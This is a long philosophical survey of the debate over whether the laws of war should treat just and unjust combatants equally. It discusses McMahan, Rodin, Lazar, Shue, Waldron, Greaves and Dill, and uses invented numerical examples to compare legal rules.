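McMahan thinks unjust combatants are almost as likely as just ones to believe in their cause. His argument for equal law doesn't depend on their sincerity, though, because he expects most soldiers who suspect their cause is unjust to claim otherwise and fight anyway. An outside verdict doesn't help much unless the soldiers accept it. For example, the UN General Assembly's condemnation of the invasion of Ukraine had little influence on Russia, which claimed to be defending itself.

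On punishment, McMahan points out that a soldier who believes his war is just won't think that a law against fighting in unjust wars applies to him. If an impartial international court tried such soldiers after the war, most would have excuses that spared them severe punishment, so the trials would waste resources. Trials by the victors would be worse, because every country at war declares itself to be in the right, and an aggressor that won could punish the people who had resisted it.

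In *Killing in War* (2009), as Otsuka summarises it, McMahan adds that soldiers who expect punishment may be less willing to surrender. The same threat could fail to keep a man out of the war, because when he joins up he considers whether his own cause is just, and only when he thinks about surrendering does he consider what the enemy believes. The threat would therefore frighten him mainly after the fighting had begun.

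The law must also be one that both sides can obey. McMahan thinks it would be absurd to let A's soldiers go unpunished for killing innocent people while prosecuting B's soldiers for war crimes. He concludes that we need rules that an unjust combatant can follow as easily as a just one, such as a ban on deliberate attacks on civilians.

### Why the civilian ban is stricter than morality

Equal law could permit both sides to do whatever morality permits the just side to do. McMahan rejects this option. Suppose a newspaper owner in A did more than anyone else to bring about the invasion, and killing him would do more to end it than destroying a bridge. McMahan thinks B's forces might then be morally permitted to kill him. He doubts that the immunity of all civilians has any basis in what he calls the deep morality of war, the moral principles that hold in war regardless of convention or law.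 He traces it to sources such as each state's interest in preserving its own society and the fact that killing people who pose no threat usually serves no military purpose.

He would still make the killing illegal, because if the law allowed it, A's forces would claim the same permission against journalists and officials in B, and B's forces would be tempted to use it more often than they should. For the same reason, he doesn't think the law should permit killing prisoners or fighting disguised as civilians.

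McMahan also thinks it is wrong for A's soldiers to kill B's soldiers, but he still wants the law to allow it. He argues that B cannot fight at all without killing soldiers, so the law has to let B do so, and that forbidding A to do the same would be "wholly inefficacious." B can generally fight well without aiming at civilians, so it loses little if the law forbids that to everyone.

### How much abuse would make an equal ban better?

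McMahan gives no figures, but a simple model with invented numbers can show what his argument depends on. Imagine a law that lets only just sides kill civilians who bear heavy responsibility for an unjust war. Each just side that uses the permission prevents *g* wrongful deaths. Each unjust side that claims it causes *h* wrongful deaths, and a share *q* of unjust sides does so. If there are as many just sides as unjust ones, the permission prevents *g* deaths for each just side and causes an average of *qh* for each unjust side. An equal ban is therefore better when

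*qh* > *g*, or *q* > *g*/*h*.

If *g* is 100 and *h* is 300, the threshold is one third. With ten just sides and ten unjust ones, the permission prevents 1,000 deaths. It is better than the ban if three of the unjust sides claim it, causing 900 deaths, but worse if four do, causing 1,200.

McMahan expects nearly every unjust side to claim the permission, so *q* is close to 1. The ban is then better whenever the harm an unjust side does with the permission (*h*) is greater than the good a just side does with it (*g*). If *h* were smaller than *g*, the ban could not be better even if every unjust side claimed the permission.

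Changing two other assumptions in the model strengthens the case for an equal ban. The model assumes that just sides never abuse the permission, but McMahan expects them to abuse it too. If each just side wrongly kills 40 people while preventing 100 deaths, the net benefit falls to 60 and the threshold to one fifth. The model also assumes equal numbers of just and unjust sides, although in some wars neither side has a just cause. If there are two unjust sides for every just one, the original threshold of one third falls to one sixth.

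McMahan's argument could be weaker than it looks, because the share *q* should include only the unjust sides that behave worse as a result of the permission. Suppose nine out of ten unjust sides claim the permission, but seven of them would have killed the same civilians under a complete ban. Then *q* is only 0.2, which is below one third, so the permission does more good than harm. The argument works only if enough unjust armies would use a permission meant for their enemies but obey a ban that applied to everyone. Such armies may be common, since a commander who sincerely thinks his war is just might act this way, but philosophers cannot establish how common they are by argument alone.

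The permission to kill enemy soldiers should instead be compared with a law that forbids A's soldiers to kill B's. If such a law would prevent almost no killings, even a small increase in vengeance or a small drop in surrenders would make it worse than equal law.

### Can a morality of rights support a law that permits wrongful killing?

In the model, the better option is the one with fewer wrongful deaths. McMahan would not accept this test for what an individual soldier may do, because he thinks people have rights that others must respect even when violating them would do some good. Yet he defends equal law by its consequences, although it permits A's crew to violate the rights of the 12 soldiers on the bridge. The philosopher David Rodin has pressed him to explain this.

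In Lazar's account, Rodin challenges equal law with the example of a society that persecutes an ethnic minority and sacrifices one member of that minority every year. In years when the authorities prevent the sacrifice, the minority suffers worse abuse, including more murders. Legalising the sacrifice might save lives, but it would clearly be wrong. Rodin thinks equal law is wrong for the same reason, because it treats the right to life of B's soldiers as something lawmakers may trade for less suffering overall. He also considers it speculative that equal law would reduce suffering.

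McMahan replies that legally permitting a kind of murder is very different from committing a murder to prevent several others. Lawmakers who permit it kill nobody and create conditions in which people violate fewer rights. In his later essay *War* (2012), McMahan adds that morality applies to us as competent moral agents, while lawmakers have to allow for false beliefs, self-interest and poor judgment. If soldiers generally act more morally when they follow the traditional rules than when they are ordered to respect people's rights, someone who believes in rights can support the traditional rules as law.

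McMahan admits that his first reply is incomplete. It doesn't answer Rodin's example, because lawmakers who legalised the sacrifice would also reduce the number of murders without killing anyone themselves.

Lazar therefore looks for differences between the two cases. Everyone knows in advance who the victims of the sacrifice will be, but nobody knows which soldiers will end up facing an unjust army, so equal rules might benefit all soldiers when states adopt them. Lazar doubts this is enough, because legal sacrifice might also reduce the risk to each member of the minority, and equal rules do nothing for people who join up only to fight in just wars. He also points out that the victim of the sacrifice is defenceless and dies to satisfy racial hatred, while soldiers are armed and have chosen a dangerous role. Killing soldiers may therefore be a lesser wrong, and a law that permits it may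 be easier to justify. But this is less convincing for conscripts, who did not choose to be soldiers.

A more important difference seems to be that in Rodin's example the authorities sometimes stop the sacrifice, so legalising it would take away protection that the victims had. If McMahan is right that a ban would not stop A's soldiers from killing B's, then equal law takes no protection away from the 12 soldiers on the bridge. But if he is wrong and a ban would have led some of A's pilots to refuse their missions, equal law has given up some people's safety to benefit others, and Rodin's objection applies again.

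Gisbertz-Astolfi proposes that the law should neither permit what A's crew did nor punish the crew for it. This would avoid part of the problem, because the law would no longer entitle anyone to kill the 12 soldiers, though it would not protect them any better.

Otsuka asks whether a justified legal permission might entirely remove the soldiers' right not to be attacked, so that A's crew would not have wronged them. He compares them with an innocent man convicted by a fair court. When the state discovers its mistake, it releases him and sometimes compensates him, which acknowledges that it wronged him. Otsuka observes that nobody thinks soldiers killed or injured in lawful attacks have a similar claim, which might suggest that they had no such right. This is weak evidence, because people's views about compensation may follow the law, and the question is whether the law reflects the soldiers'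 moral rights.

Otsuka also offers McMahan a way to resist the argument. The philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished basic principles from "rules of regulation", which people may adopt merely to cope with the unjust beliefs and behaviour of others. If equal law is a rule of that kind, nobody can lose moral rights just because the law is useful.

### Does the law save the revisionists from pacifism?

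Revisionists have also used equal law to defend their moral theory against Lazar's dilemma about how much responsibility makes a person liable to be killed. If only a large share of responsibility makes someone liable, B's crew cannot tell which conscripts on A's bridge are liable, so the theory seems to forbid the attack, along with almost every other act of war. Philosophers call this result contingent pacifism, the view that a just war is possible in principle but we should not fight any we are likely to face. A lower threshold avoids pacifism but makes many of A's civilians liable to be killed.

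Revisionists answer that soldiers don't have to apply the theory in the field. They can follow international humanitarian law, which lets B's crew attack A's soldiers and protects A's civilians.

Lazar replies that this only avoids the problem. If killing a conscript who is not liable violates his most basic right, a legal permission cannot make it acceptable. If it could, the revisionists' theory would have no bearing on what B's crew ought to do.

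He makes a similar point about civilians. A utilitarian may answer the objection that his theory could justify slavery by saying that slavery never actually produces the greatest happiness. Even if that is true, a person's freedom should not depend on that calculation. Likewise, the law may protect A's taxpayers, but a theory with a low threshold for liability still implies that B's soldiers would not wrong those taxpayers by killing them.

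Lazar also argues that revisionists have to take account of a soldier's doubts about his own side. Revisionists usually regard violating people's rights as much worse than failing to prevent others from doing so. On that view, even a small chance of being on the unjust side is a strong reason not to fight. Lazar concludes that soldiers could fight only if they were almost certain their war was justified, and he thinks soldiers in real wars can rarely be that certain. His conclusion seems too pessimistic about clear cases. A Ukrainian soldier in 2022 had very good reason to believe his country was resisting aggression. The argument is stronger for a soldier whose government sends him to intervene in another country's civil war.

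These criticisms count against the revisionists' account of liability, but they do little to weaken the practical case for equal law. Lazar agrees with McMahan that lawmakers have to allow for some predictable wrongdoing. To avoid pacifism, he would accept that, when it is the lesser evil, soldiers may kill people who still have their right to life. B's crew could then be justified in bombing the bridge even though some of the conscripts on it were not liable. But revisionists would then have to treat rights as less absolute than most of them do now.

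### What should a soldier do when law and morality conflict?

If law and morality differ, soldiers sometimes have to choose between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent work on just war has paid too little attention to that choice. McMahan's answer, as set out in *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war* (Greaves 2016), is that a legal or moral requirement or prohibition takes priority over a mere permission. If a pilot from A realises that the invasion is unjust, he should refuse to bomb the bridge even though IHL permits it. If a soldier from B is morally permitted, but not required, to kill the newspaper owner, he should obey the law and not kill him. If morality *requires* the killing, he should break the law openly and ask the court for leniency on the ground that he was morally justified.

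Lazar doubts that McMahan can explain why a soldier should obey the law when it forbids a killing that morality permits. One of McMahan's reasons is that the law exists partly so that soldiers don't have to make moral judgments when they cannot think clearly. Lazar objects that if the law has exceptions, a soldier must examine every case to see whether it is one of them, and so must still make the judgment. This objection seems too strong. A nurse can follow a hospital's rules without rethinking them for each patient and still notice an obvious emergency that calls for departing from them.

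Lazar's other objection is harder to answer. Soldiers have duties to protect their comrades and their country. If killing a liable civilian would save comrades' lives, morality may require it, and then by McMahan's own rule the soldier should break the law. Such conflicts could be common if many civilians are liable.

McMahan's second reason for obeying the law is that even a justified breach encourages other soldiers to commit unjustified ones. Lazar answers that this reason wouldn't apply if the breach stayed secret or the enemy couldn't retaliate.

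It could also require great sacrifice. Suppose B's infantry can take a building by entering it, at serious risk to themselves, or call in an air strike that would kill civilians from A who are inside. If those civilians are liable, B's infantry could morally shift the risk onto them, but IHL may require the soldiers to accept some of it. Drivers usually lose only a little time by obeying a speed limit, whereas soldiers who obey this rule could die to prevent wrongs that other people might commit later.

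Lazar adds that if soldiers do have a duty to make this sacrifice, it is a moral duty, and the law plays no part in it. This overlooks that the law can affect how much harm a breach causes, because an enemy is more likely to retaliate when a killing breaks a rule that both sides have accepted.

Greaves thinks that McMahan exaggerates how far the morality of war differs from the best laws for it. She argues that if soldiers are bad at judging liability in battle, lawmakers have a reason to leave liability out of the rules, and soldiers also have a *moral* reason to rely on those rules. Her argument assumes that the consequences of adopting a moral code help to determine whether it is correct, which McMahan denies. He can still agree that a soldier who knows his judgment is unreliable should usually not act on it. The philosopher Henry Shue goes further than Greaves and denies that the morality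 of war can conflict with the best possible laws of war.

### Why only "at present"?

McMahan defends equal law only "at present". He claims only that it may work as well as any law could under existing conditions, and he wants law and morality to be as close as possible in the long run.

McMahan also recognises that equal rules may have a drawback that his argument for them leaves out. Rules that limit the damage of war also reduce what a leader risks by starting one, even when the leader's cause is unjust. He thinks the expectation of limited damage may have made the First World War easier to start, at a time when states recognised almost no limits on going to war. The Charter's ban on aggression should make this effect weaker today, but the break-even model leaves the effect out because it counts only deaths in wars that have already begun.

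McMahan's view on equal law would change most if an impartial international court could rule on whether a war was lawful, preferably before the war began or during it. He would also want a more detailed law on when states may go to war, and better moral training for soldiers. The court would supply the authority that is now missing, but its ruling would restrain an unjust army only if the soldiers believed it or feared the consequences of ignoring it.

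## Can the morality of war be separated from its laws?

McMahan's position requires two codes for war. Under the deep morality of war, A's crew wrongs the 12 soldiers on the bridge, but the law, which people design for its effects, permits the crew to kill them. In a 2008 chapter, *Do We Need a "Morality of War"?*, the philosopher Henry Shue said he found this position unintelligible. He thinks war needs only one code, and that the best laws we could write for war are its morality.

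Greaves explains that philosophers adopt one view or the other in response to a problem with the revisionists' theory of liability, which seems to lead to contingent pacifism because soldiers almost never know who is liable. One response is to outlaw all war, but she finds this implausible and has never seen anyone advocate it. McMahan keeps the theory of liability and separates it from the law, while Shue denies that the theory describes the morality of war.

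### One morality with different rules

Shue thinks that all of morality rests on the same "fundamental moral considerations", such as concern for people's well-being and opposition to cruelty. More specific rules follow from these and vary with the circumstances. In ordinary life, concern for well-being supports a ban on nearly all killing. In war, the same concern supports rules about whom soldiers may kill and whom they must spare. So the important contrast for Shue is between rules for ordinary life and rules for war. He thinks McMahan applies rules that suit ordinary life to war, where they don't fit.

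Medicine has a similar pattern. On a normal night, an emergency department treats the sickest patients first. After an earthquake, with hundreds injured and only four surgeons, doctors may pass over the worst cases to save more people. They care about their patients as much as before, but they follow a different rule. It would be odd to say that only the normal rule expresses the real ethics of medicine and that the earthquake rule is just a convenient regulation.

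Combat is different above all because the fighters know so little. To judge which soldiers on A's bridge were liable, B's crew would have to know whether each of the 12 had volunteered, what he believed about the invasion and how much he had contributed to it. Suppose the crew knew that 80 per cent of A's soldiers were liable, an invented figure. If the 12 were a random sample, the chance that all of them were liable would be 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent. Aiming the bombs more carefully would not improve those odds. But the crew can usually tell soldiers from civilians, so they can follow a rule based on that distinction. Shue and the political scientist Janina Dill have since argued for basing the rules on military necessity instead of liability.

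McMahan can accept all of this about information and still reject Shue's conclusion. Ignorance affects what B's crew can reasonably do and how much we should blame them, but it doesn't obviously change what the men on the bridge are entitled to. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle may have done her job perfectly, but she has still poisoned the patient. Likewise, on McMahan's view, a conscript whom A's police dragged from his home may keep his right to life, even if nobody in B could have known it.

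A right that nobody can take into account in battle still seems useful, though Shue might disagree. B's government could take it into account by choosing a blockade over an air campaign that would kill thousands of conscripts, or by making it easy for them to desert.

Another difficulty concerns Shue's claim that "one morally ought to obey the morally best laws". He means the best laws that war could have, so he can still condemn existing laws. But following even the best general rule can be wrong in a particular case. Even if a road has the best possible speed limit, a father driving a dying child at three in the morning may be right to exceed it. Shue can reply that the best law would have an exception for emergencies.

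Some exceptions to the laws of war would invite too much abuse to be worth writing down, and McMahan thinks an exception for killing A's newspaper owner is one of them. It doesn't follow that killing the owner would be wrong if B knew exactly what he had done and his death would end the war. Shue's point about information is also weakest here, because an intelligence service could study the owner for months, while a pilot has only minutes to decide.

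More time doesn't remove bias, though. Greaves gives the example of someone who has promised to telephone a tiresome aunt and then receives an invitation to a party. If he tries to calculate whether breaking the promise would do more good than harm, he will be tempted to underestimate his aunt's disappointment. An intelligence service that wants a man dead is similarly tempted to overestimate what his death would achieve. So B may have good reason to follow the rule even after months of study, though it is less clear whether B always does.

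### Even if the cause is just, only if the conduct is lawful

Shue reads the laws of war as conditions on a party that is justified in fighting. Even if B is justified in resisting the invasion, its soldiers may fight only if they spare civilians, avoid excessive harm and keep the other rules. On this reading, A's forces use the same rules without having the justification that the rules presuppose. Shue's view therefore differs from Walzer's moral equality of combatants, because Shue doesn't say that soldiers on both sides have the same moral right to kill.

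An unjust combatant who obeys the law is therefore still not fully justified. By sparing prisoners, a soldier from A avoids committing a further wrong, but he does not acquire a justification for the invasion. (Whether he can really keep all the rules is a separate question, because it is hard to say what good an aggressor could weigh against civilian deaths.)

Shue can say that A's pilot ought to refuse to bomb the bridge and still claim that people ought to obey the best laws. IHL doesn't require the pilot to bomb it, so he breaks no law of war by refusing, although he may break A's own military law.

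Shue's reading is only partly convincing as a description of existing law. It fits the preamble of the first Additional Protocol, but a rule that only set a condition on justified fighters would give A's crew nothing, whereas Article 43 and combatant privilege both benefit the crew. This problem is smaller if Haque is right that Article 43 grants only an immunity from punishment. Shue could also say that he is explaining why such rules are worth having, whatever their drafters intended.

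Shue and McMahan both think that A's crew lacked a full justification for killing the 12 soldiers, and both support a law that treats the two crews alike. They disagree mainly about B. If B's crew kills a conscript who is not liable, McMahan thinks the crew has infringed his right to life, even if some greater good justifies the killing. Shue thinks liability of this kind is the wrong standard for judging an attack in war. If B's agents kill the newspaper owner, McMahan thinks they may have done something morally permissible that the law was right to forbid. Shue thinks the killing is wrong if the best law forbids it.

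### Is symmetric law like a law that regulates slavery?

Rodin (2007) rejects both the symmetry thesis and the independence thesis. He thinks the norms of war should sometimes give the two sides different rights and duties. He later criticised McMahan and Shue, comparing symmetric law to a law that regulates slavery.

A law could let owners keep slaves but forbid them to maim slaves or sell children away from their parents. The slaves might suffer less than they would with no law, but the law would still be outrageous, because it would grant a legal right to do something that nobody is morally permitted to do. Symmetric law likewise makes A's invasion less brutal, but it also gives A's crew a legal right to kill people who are defending their country.

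Shue replied in 2013 that war, unlike slavery, is sometimes justified. The law should abolish slavery rather than set rules for keeping slaves properly, but soldiers who fight a justified war need rules for fighting it. On the "even if, only if" reading, the laws of war exist for these soldiers.

This reply shows that the laws of war have a proper use, which a slave code lacks. But Rodin objects to what the law gives A, and B's need for rules doesn't explain why A's crew should benefit from them. Hospitals need rules for surgery, but an impostor who follows them perfectly can still go to prison for assault. To explain why B should not try A's crew, Shue has to rely on practical reasons like McMahan's, such as the risk of vengeful trials and the need to encourage surrender. His reply therefore depends on the same predictions about how armies behave.

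The slavery analogy has its own weakness, because it treats every rule in a slave code as equally objectionable. A ban on maiming slaves wrongs nobody. The objectionable part is the owner's legal title, which lets him send the police after a slave who runs away. Much of IHL resembles the ban on maiming. When it forbids A's soldiers to shoot prisoners or bomb homes, B's people lose nothing. Only the right to take part in hostilities and the immunity from trial resemble the owner's title, and they do so imperfectly, because B's soldiers have the same right and immunity, while the slave gains nothing comparable from his owner's title.

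Rodin's analogy is therefore a good reason to deny that the law entitles A's crew to kill, but a weaker reason to put them on trial or to give the two sides different rules.

### Is war too different from peace?

Walzer defends the special character of war more directly. In his 2006 reply to McMahan, he objected that McMahan's careful account of individual responsibility would fit war only if war were a peacetime activity. He thinks war is coercive and collective. Governments conscript soldiers, train them to obey and control much of what they know, and the soldiers then fight as members of an army. In his view, judging each soldier as a lone attacker misunderstands what the soldier is doing.

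Walzer calls the rules that govern this activity the war convention. He traces them to a mixture of customs, professional codes, legal precepts, religious and philosophical principles and arrangements between enemies, and considers the convention one of the more imperfect of human artefacts. McMahan finds it puzzling that a convention people made from such varied materials could deprive a soldier of B of his right not to be killed. According to McMahan, the classical just war writers thought the laws of war were part of the natural order, so they did not need to explain how a human invention could have this effect.

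Coercion and collective action also occur in peacetime. Suppose a drug cartel forces 3,000 young men into its ranks, drills them and fights the police for control of a city. Hardly anyone would say that these men have a moral right to kill police officers. Walzer could answer that the cartel has no political cause, but McMahan has asked how people could gain permission to kill merely by pursuing political goals together. Walzer would have to answer that question to show that A's crew has a moral right to bomb the bridge.

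Shue avoids the problem because he doesn't give A's crew that right, but the cartel raises a different problem for him. His rules depend on circumstances, and street fighting against 3,000 gunmen may leave the police knowing as little about each gunman as soldiers know about their enemies. At some point, Shue should therefore let the police fight by something like the rules of war and shoot gunmen whom they would normally have to try to arrest. That may be right in an extreme case, but he needs to say how bad conditions must become before the ordinary rules stop applying.

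### When nobody can tell which side is in the right

So far the problem has been what soldiers know about individual enemies. The political theorist Pablo Kalmanovitz focuses instead on the war itself, and argues that symmetric law suits a world in which it is often really uncertain which side has a just cause.

This gives symmetric law a better foundation than the fact that governments lie or deceive themselves. Suppose A and B claim the same valley under contradictory treaties. A's people lived there until B expelled them 40 years ago, B's people have built towns there since, and each army has reason to fear that the other will strike first. A careful outsider might study the dispute for a year and still not know who was in the right. A law that gave extra rights to the just side would then require a verdict that the evidence does not support, while equal rules would reflect what anyone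 can know.

Revisionists can agree with much of this, since they don't claim that the just side is always obvious. They can also reply that uncertainty is a reason to treat both sides alike, but not a reason to permit both to fight. If neither army can know that it is in the right, perhaps neither should fight, as Lazar's argument about soldiers' doubts suggests. The case for permitting both needs a further claim, such as Greaves's suggestion that armies would disregard a law that made all actual wars illegal.

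Like Vattel's argument, this one doesn't cover clear cases such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In such cases, supporters of symmetric law have to rely on its practical benefits, or on the danger that an exception for clear cases would spread to doubtful ones.

### Could criticism weaken the rules?

Even if McMahan's deep morality is correct, announcing it may be dangerous. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises this worry, mainly about the rule against targeting civilians. In *Civilians, Terrorism, and Deadly Serious Conventions*, Waldron (2009) examines the suggestion that the rule is only a useful convention. One motive for this view is McMahan's complaint that the rule protects civilians who have willingly contributed to an unjust war.

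A convention can be much more serious than a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Waldron argues that if we took away the laws of war, the ordinary prohibition of murder would remain. The laws of war make an exception to that prohibition for killing combatants. A soldier who deliberately kills civilians is outside the exception, so he has committed murder and not merely ignored a useful arrangement.

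In *Deep Morality and the Laws of War* (2018), Waldron adds that these laws "are not robust" and that criticism may weaken them without putting anything effective in their place. He also thinks that philosophers underestimate the demands on the rules. Soldiers must be able to apply them amid fear, confusion and violence, so the rules need technical features that make little sense as philosophical principles. He acknowledges that McMahan doesn't present his critique as a programme of legal reform, but still urges the utmost caution.

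Whether he is right depends partly on who hears the criticism and what they do with it. Waldron fears that a soldier who learns that some enemy civilians are morally liable will become less careful about killing them. McMahan hopes that the same soldier will also learn that he has no right to fight in an unjust war, and refuse to go. Waldron's fear seems reasonable because refusing an order takes more courage than becoming less careful about enemy civilians, but that is a guess about psychology, not evidence that philosophical criticism has harmed anyone.

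Waldron's warning also doesn't show that McMahan's theory is false. A weakness in a vaccination programme is real even if a doctor has good reason to keep quiet about it. The danger Waldron describes is evidence against a moral code only if the effects of accepting the code help to make it correct.

### Greaves's attempt at a reconciliation

Greaves explores a theory of that kind, global consequentialism, which evaluates everything by its consequences, including laws, motives, character traits and ways of making decisions. Its central formula is roughly that the right *F* for role *R* is the one that has better consequences in that role than any alternative, or than having none.

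Global consequentialism differs from simple act-consequentialism, which evaluates only acts and notoriously implies that a sheriff should execute an innocent man if this would calm a murderous mob. It also differs from rule-consequentialism, which selects the best rules and then judges acts by whether they follow them. Global consequentialism gives neither acts nor rules this special place, and it always evaluates things for a particular role. So the best laws to enact may not be the best laws to campaign for, and the best principles to act on may not be the best ones for blaming people.

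Applied to war, this supports McMahan on one point. States need laws that courts can enforce and everyone can understand, but a conscientious soldier's private principles need not meet that standard. The best principles for each role could therefore differ, so Shue is wrong to call such a difference incoherent. McMahan himself explains the difference by saying that nobody created morality by agreement. Greaves agrees that nobody did, but thinks consequences could still be relevant to what morality contains.

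Greaves's theory also offers an explanation missing from Shue's account, which never says how fundamental moral considerations give rise to different rules in different circumstances. She suggests that these considerations amount to a theory of which outcomes are better, and that the formula then picks the rules with the best results in each setting. This is why she claims that McMahan exaggerates the gap between the morality of war and its best laws.

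The theory could give more than one answer about the conscript on A's bridge. In the version Greaves calls "thick", the claim that people have a right to life is true if and only if the best moral system for the relevant purpose includes that right. If nobody specifies the purpose, the claim may have no definite truth value. Perhaps the best principles for a pilot would give the conscript no right against attack, while the best principles for B's government in deciding whether to compensate his family would recognise such a right. Shue would then be right about the pilot and McMahan about the government.

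McMahan has little reason to accept this, because he denies that consequences determine the content of morality. Greaves concedes that defenders of basic rights will find her view radical. They would say that the conscript has a right to life even if recognising it served no purpose.

Her theory also leaves one of McMahan's problems unsolved. Killing the newspaper owner might have the best consequences, while the best law forbids it and the best way of making decisions in wartime would lead B's agents to reject it. Under global consequentialism, the same act can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Greaves recognises that the theory faces such conflicts generally. She suggests that one might also evaluate methods of resolving them by their consequences, but she doesn't work this out.

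### How much of the dispute is about words?

McMahan and Shue would both tell most pilots on most missions for B to attack soldiers, spare civilians and not try to judge each person's guilt. McMahan would call this following the law because one's moral judgment is unreliable, while Shue would call it following the morality of war. If they also agreed about whom to blame and what B owed the dead, they would differ only in vocabulary.

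They could still disagree about facts. Shue's view depends on the claim that people in war can rarely judge one another's responsibility. If armies could make such judgments quickly, reliably and without bias, Shue's own principles would seem to favour rules that took responsibility into account. His support for the present rules is therefore conditional, much like McMahan's, who defends equal law only "at present". Evidence could also bear on whether public criticism weakens restraint and how often both sides in a war have a plausible case.

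A moral disagreement would remain even if they settled all of those questions. Suppose B's crew obeys every rule and kills a conscript who had twice tried to desert, though nobody in B could have known this. After the war, his mother asks B for compensation. On McMahan's theory, B may owe her this because its crew infringed her son's right to life. If Shue is right that the crew followed the correct moral rules for war, B might still help her out of compassion, but it is much harder to see why B would owe her anything.

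## Should the laws of war reduce total harm or spare those who are not liable?

McMahan and Shue both accept a law that lets B's crew kill a conscript who has done almost nothing to lose his right to life, but they disagree about its purpose. An example with invented numbers shows why this disagreement matters.

Suppose lawmakers can give B's army one of two rules. Rule S, the symmetric rule we have now, lets it attack any of A's combatants but none of A's civilians. Rule L lets it attack only people who are liable, whether or not they wear a uniform. A's army fights the same way in either case, because it ignores any law that forbids it to fight. Under S, the war kills 800 people, 500 of whom are not liable. Under L, B's army spares many of A's conscripts but attacks some officials and arms manufacturers. The war lasts longer, because B has to work around units it may not attack, and it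 kills 1,000 people, 350 of whom are not liable.

Anyone who wants as few deaths as possible will choose S, which saves 200 more lives than L. Anyone who mainly wants to spare people who are not liable will choose L, which saves 150 more of them, although 350 more liable people die. Positions in between count the death of a liable person as a fraction *w* of the death of someone who is not liable. S then scores 500 + 300*w* and L scores 350 + 650*w*. A lower score is better, so L is preferable if *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

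### Limiting the killing

Dill and Shue (2012), in *Limiting the Killing in War*, come closest to choosing S for the first reason. They think that once armies are fighting, no rule can reliably separate justified killings from unjustified ones, so the best that rules can do is limit all killing. This is partly because soldiers know so little about one another, but even if they knew everything, the harm soldiers suffer would not match their liability. Three men may make the same decision to join an unjust war, after which one comes home unhurt, one comes home paralysed and one bleeds to death from a grenade wound. A man either meets the threshold for liability or doesn't, while injuries range from minor to horrific. Dill and Shue conclude that combat never distributes harm as fairly as a rule based on liability implies.

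A law that forbade all killing would not limit it much, because a government at war wants to win and may ignore rules that make winning impossible. Dill and Shue therefore want the law to allow only some of the killing that is militarily necessary. But this restricts very little until we know what the killing has to be necessary for, since a general who wants to break the enemy's morale may think it necessary to burn a city.

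They find the answer in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the first formal treaty to ban a category of weapons, explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Its drafters, all military men, wrote in the preamble that the only legitimate object of states during war is "to weaken the military forces of the enemy". This aim assumes that weakening those forces can be enough, since a country whose army can no longer fight can no longer resist, however rich or determined it is. Dill and Shue call this the St Petersburg assumption.

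The assumption narrows the meaning of military necessity. It defines the goal as military victory, so an army cannot justify an attack by citing its government's political aims, such as regime change or a stronger negotiating position. It also limits the means, because an army that can win by weakening the enemy's forces directly doesn't need to weaken them indirectly by terrorising the civilians who support them. This holds even if terror would also work, or work faster, because the law only has to leave open one kind of means that can succeed.

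The result is a line between combatants and civilians. B may attack the soldiers on the bridge because it cannot defeat A's army without engaging the people A has chosen to fight for it. Civilians are not allowed to fight, so B can presume it doesn't need to attack them. B may not kill the newspaper owner who promoted the invasion, even if his death would shorten the war, and A may not bomb B's suburbs to make voters demand surrender. A necessary attack must still meet the law's other requirements, including proportionality.

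Dill and Shue's view does not imply that an army should kill as many soldiers as possible. They illustrate the absurdity of that aim with the American "body-count" strategy in Vietnam. But their view does not protect the conscript who tried to desert, and they acknowledge and accept this moral drawback.

The assumption also affects when a state may go to war. If B could win only by terrorising civilians, it would have no permissible way to fight. Dill and Shue therefore keep only half of Walzer's independence thesis. An aggressor can still fight within the rules, but a state cannot justifiably go to war if it can win only by breaking them.

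The hardest case for their view is one in which A intends to exterminate B's people, and B can prevent it only by bombing A's cities. Walzer would allow the bombing under his doctrine of supreme emergency, which covers threats to a community's survival. Dill and Shue reply that governments at war routinely claim self-defence, so an exception for it would amount to abandoning the rule. They would rather have other states rescue B, and they suggest that a state that vetoed a rescue in the Security Council would share responsibility for the civilians B then killed. The risk of routine self-defence claims is a good reason not to write the exception into law, but that doesn't help B if no state rescues it. Dill and Shue may leave open the possibility that B could then bomb A's cities, since they say that B need not give up the assumption at least *until* the Council has failed to act.

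Dill and Shue also care about more than the number of deaths. Soldiers have long argued that fighting more harshly is kinder because the war ends sooner; in the Lieber Code's words, "Sharp wars are brief." Someone who cared only about the total would have to take that argument seriously. Dill and Shue reject it, because an instruction to kill whoever's death would bring victory soonest restrains nobody. They add that they have no idea what it would mean to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives for a net gain. No workable rule, in their view, protects the conscript, so they would choose S because soldiers can follow it and it protects civilians, not merely because 800 is less than 1,000.

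### Shifting harm to those responsible

McMahan thinks the laws of war should ideally have the same aim as the law of self-defence, which is to make unavoidable harm fall on the people responsible for the threat instead of on the innocent. He calls this preventive justice, and he thinks reducing the frequency and destructiveness of war is the wrong goal. If two robbers attack a shopkeeper and she can save herself only by killing both, a law that minimised deaths would require her to die. Actual law lets her kill them, because they are responsible for the fact that somebody has to die.

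In the example, this favours L if he gives a liable person's death less than three sevenths of the weight of an innocent person's. He doesn't say how much weight it should have, only that harm to wrongful attackers does not matter in exactly the same way as harm to their victims. He also accepts that the need to avoid great harm can outweigh justice, so he could consistently choose S if L led to 100,000 deaths instead of 1,000.

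Dill and Shue's example of the three recruits is the most serious difficulty for this view. If a man's only fault is that he believed his government and enlisted, it is hard to see how justice could require him to lose his legs. McMahan can answer with his distinction between liability and desert. Suppose a careless hiker starts a rockfall, and a ranger can send the rocks only towards the hiker or towards a sleeping camper. The hiker doesn't deserve to die, but it is fairer for the rocks to hit him than to hit the camper.

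Dill and Shue accept the distinction but insist that the harm must be appropriate to the degree of liability. McMahan's answer works best when somebody has to die and the only question is who, and less well when B uses artillery that maims 40 slightly responsible men to take a hill it might have captured anyway.

### Helping soldiers do better

Even if lawmakers could prove that S has the best results, a soldier who has the newspaper owner in his sights could still ask why *he* should obey it. Haque thinks we cannot answer him by saying that S reduces harm. That gives lawmakers a reason to adopt S, but this soldier may be able to do more good by breaking it.

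Haque therefore proposes that the laws of war should instead help soldiers conform to the morality of war. In his book *Law and Morality at War* (2017), he builds on a theory of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people should follow an authority if doing so makes them more likely to act as they ought to than relying on their own judgment would. For example, a patient treats a medicine label as this kind of authority when she takes the dose on the label instead of the dose that feels right.

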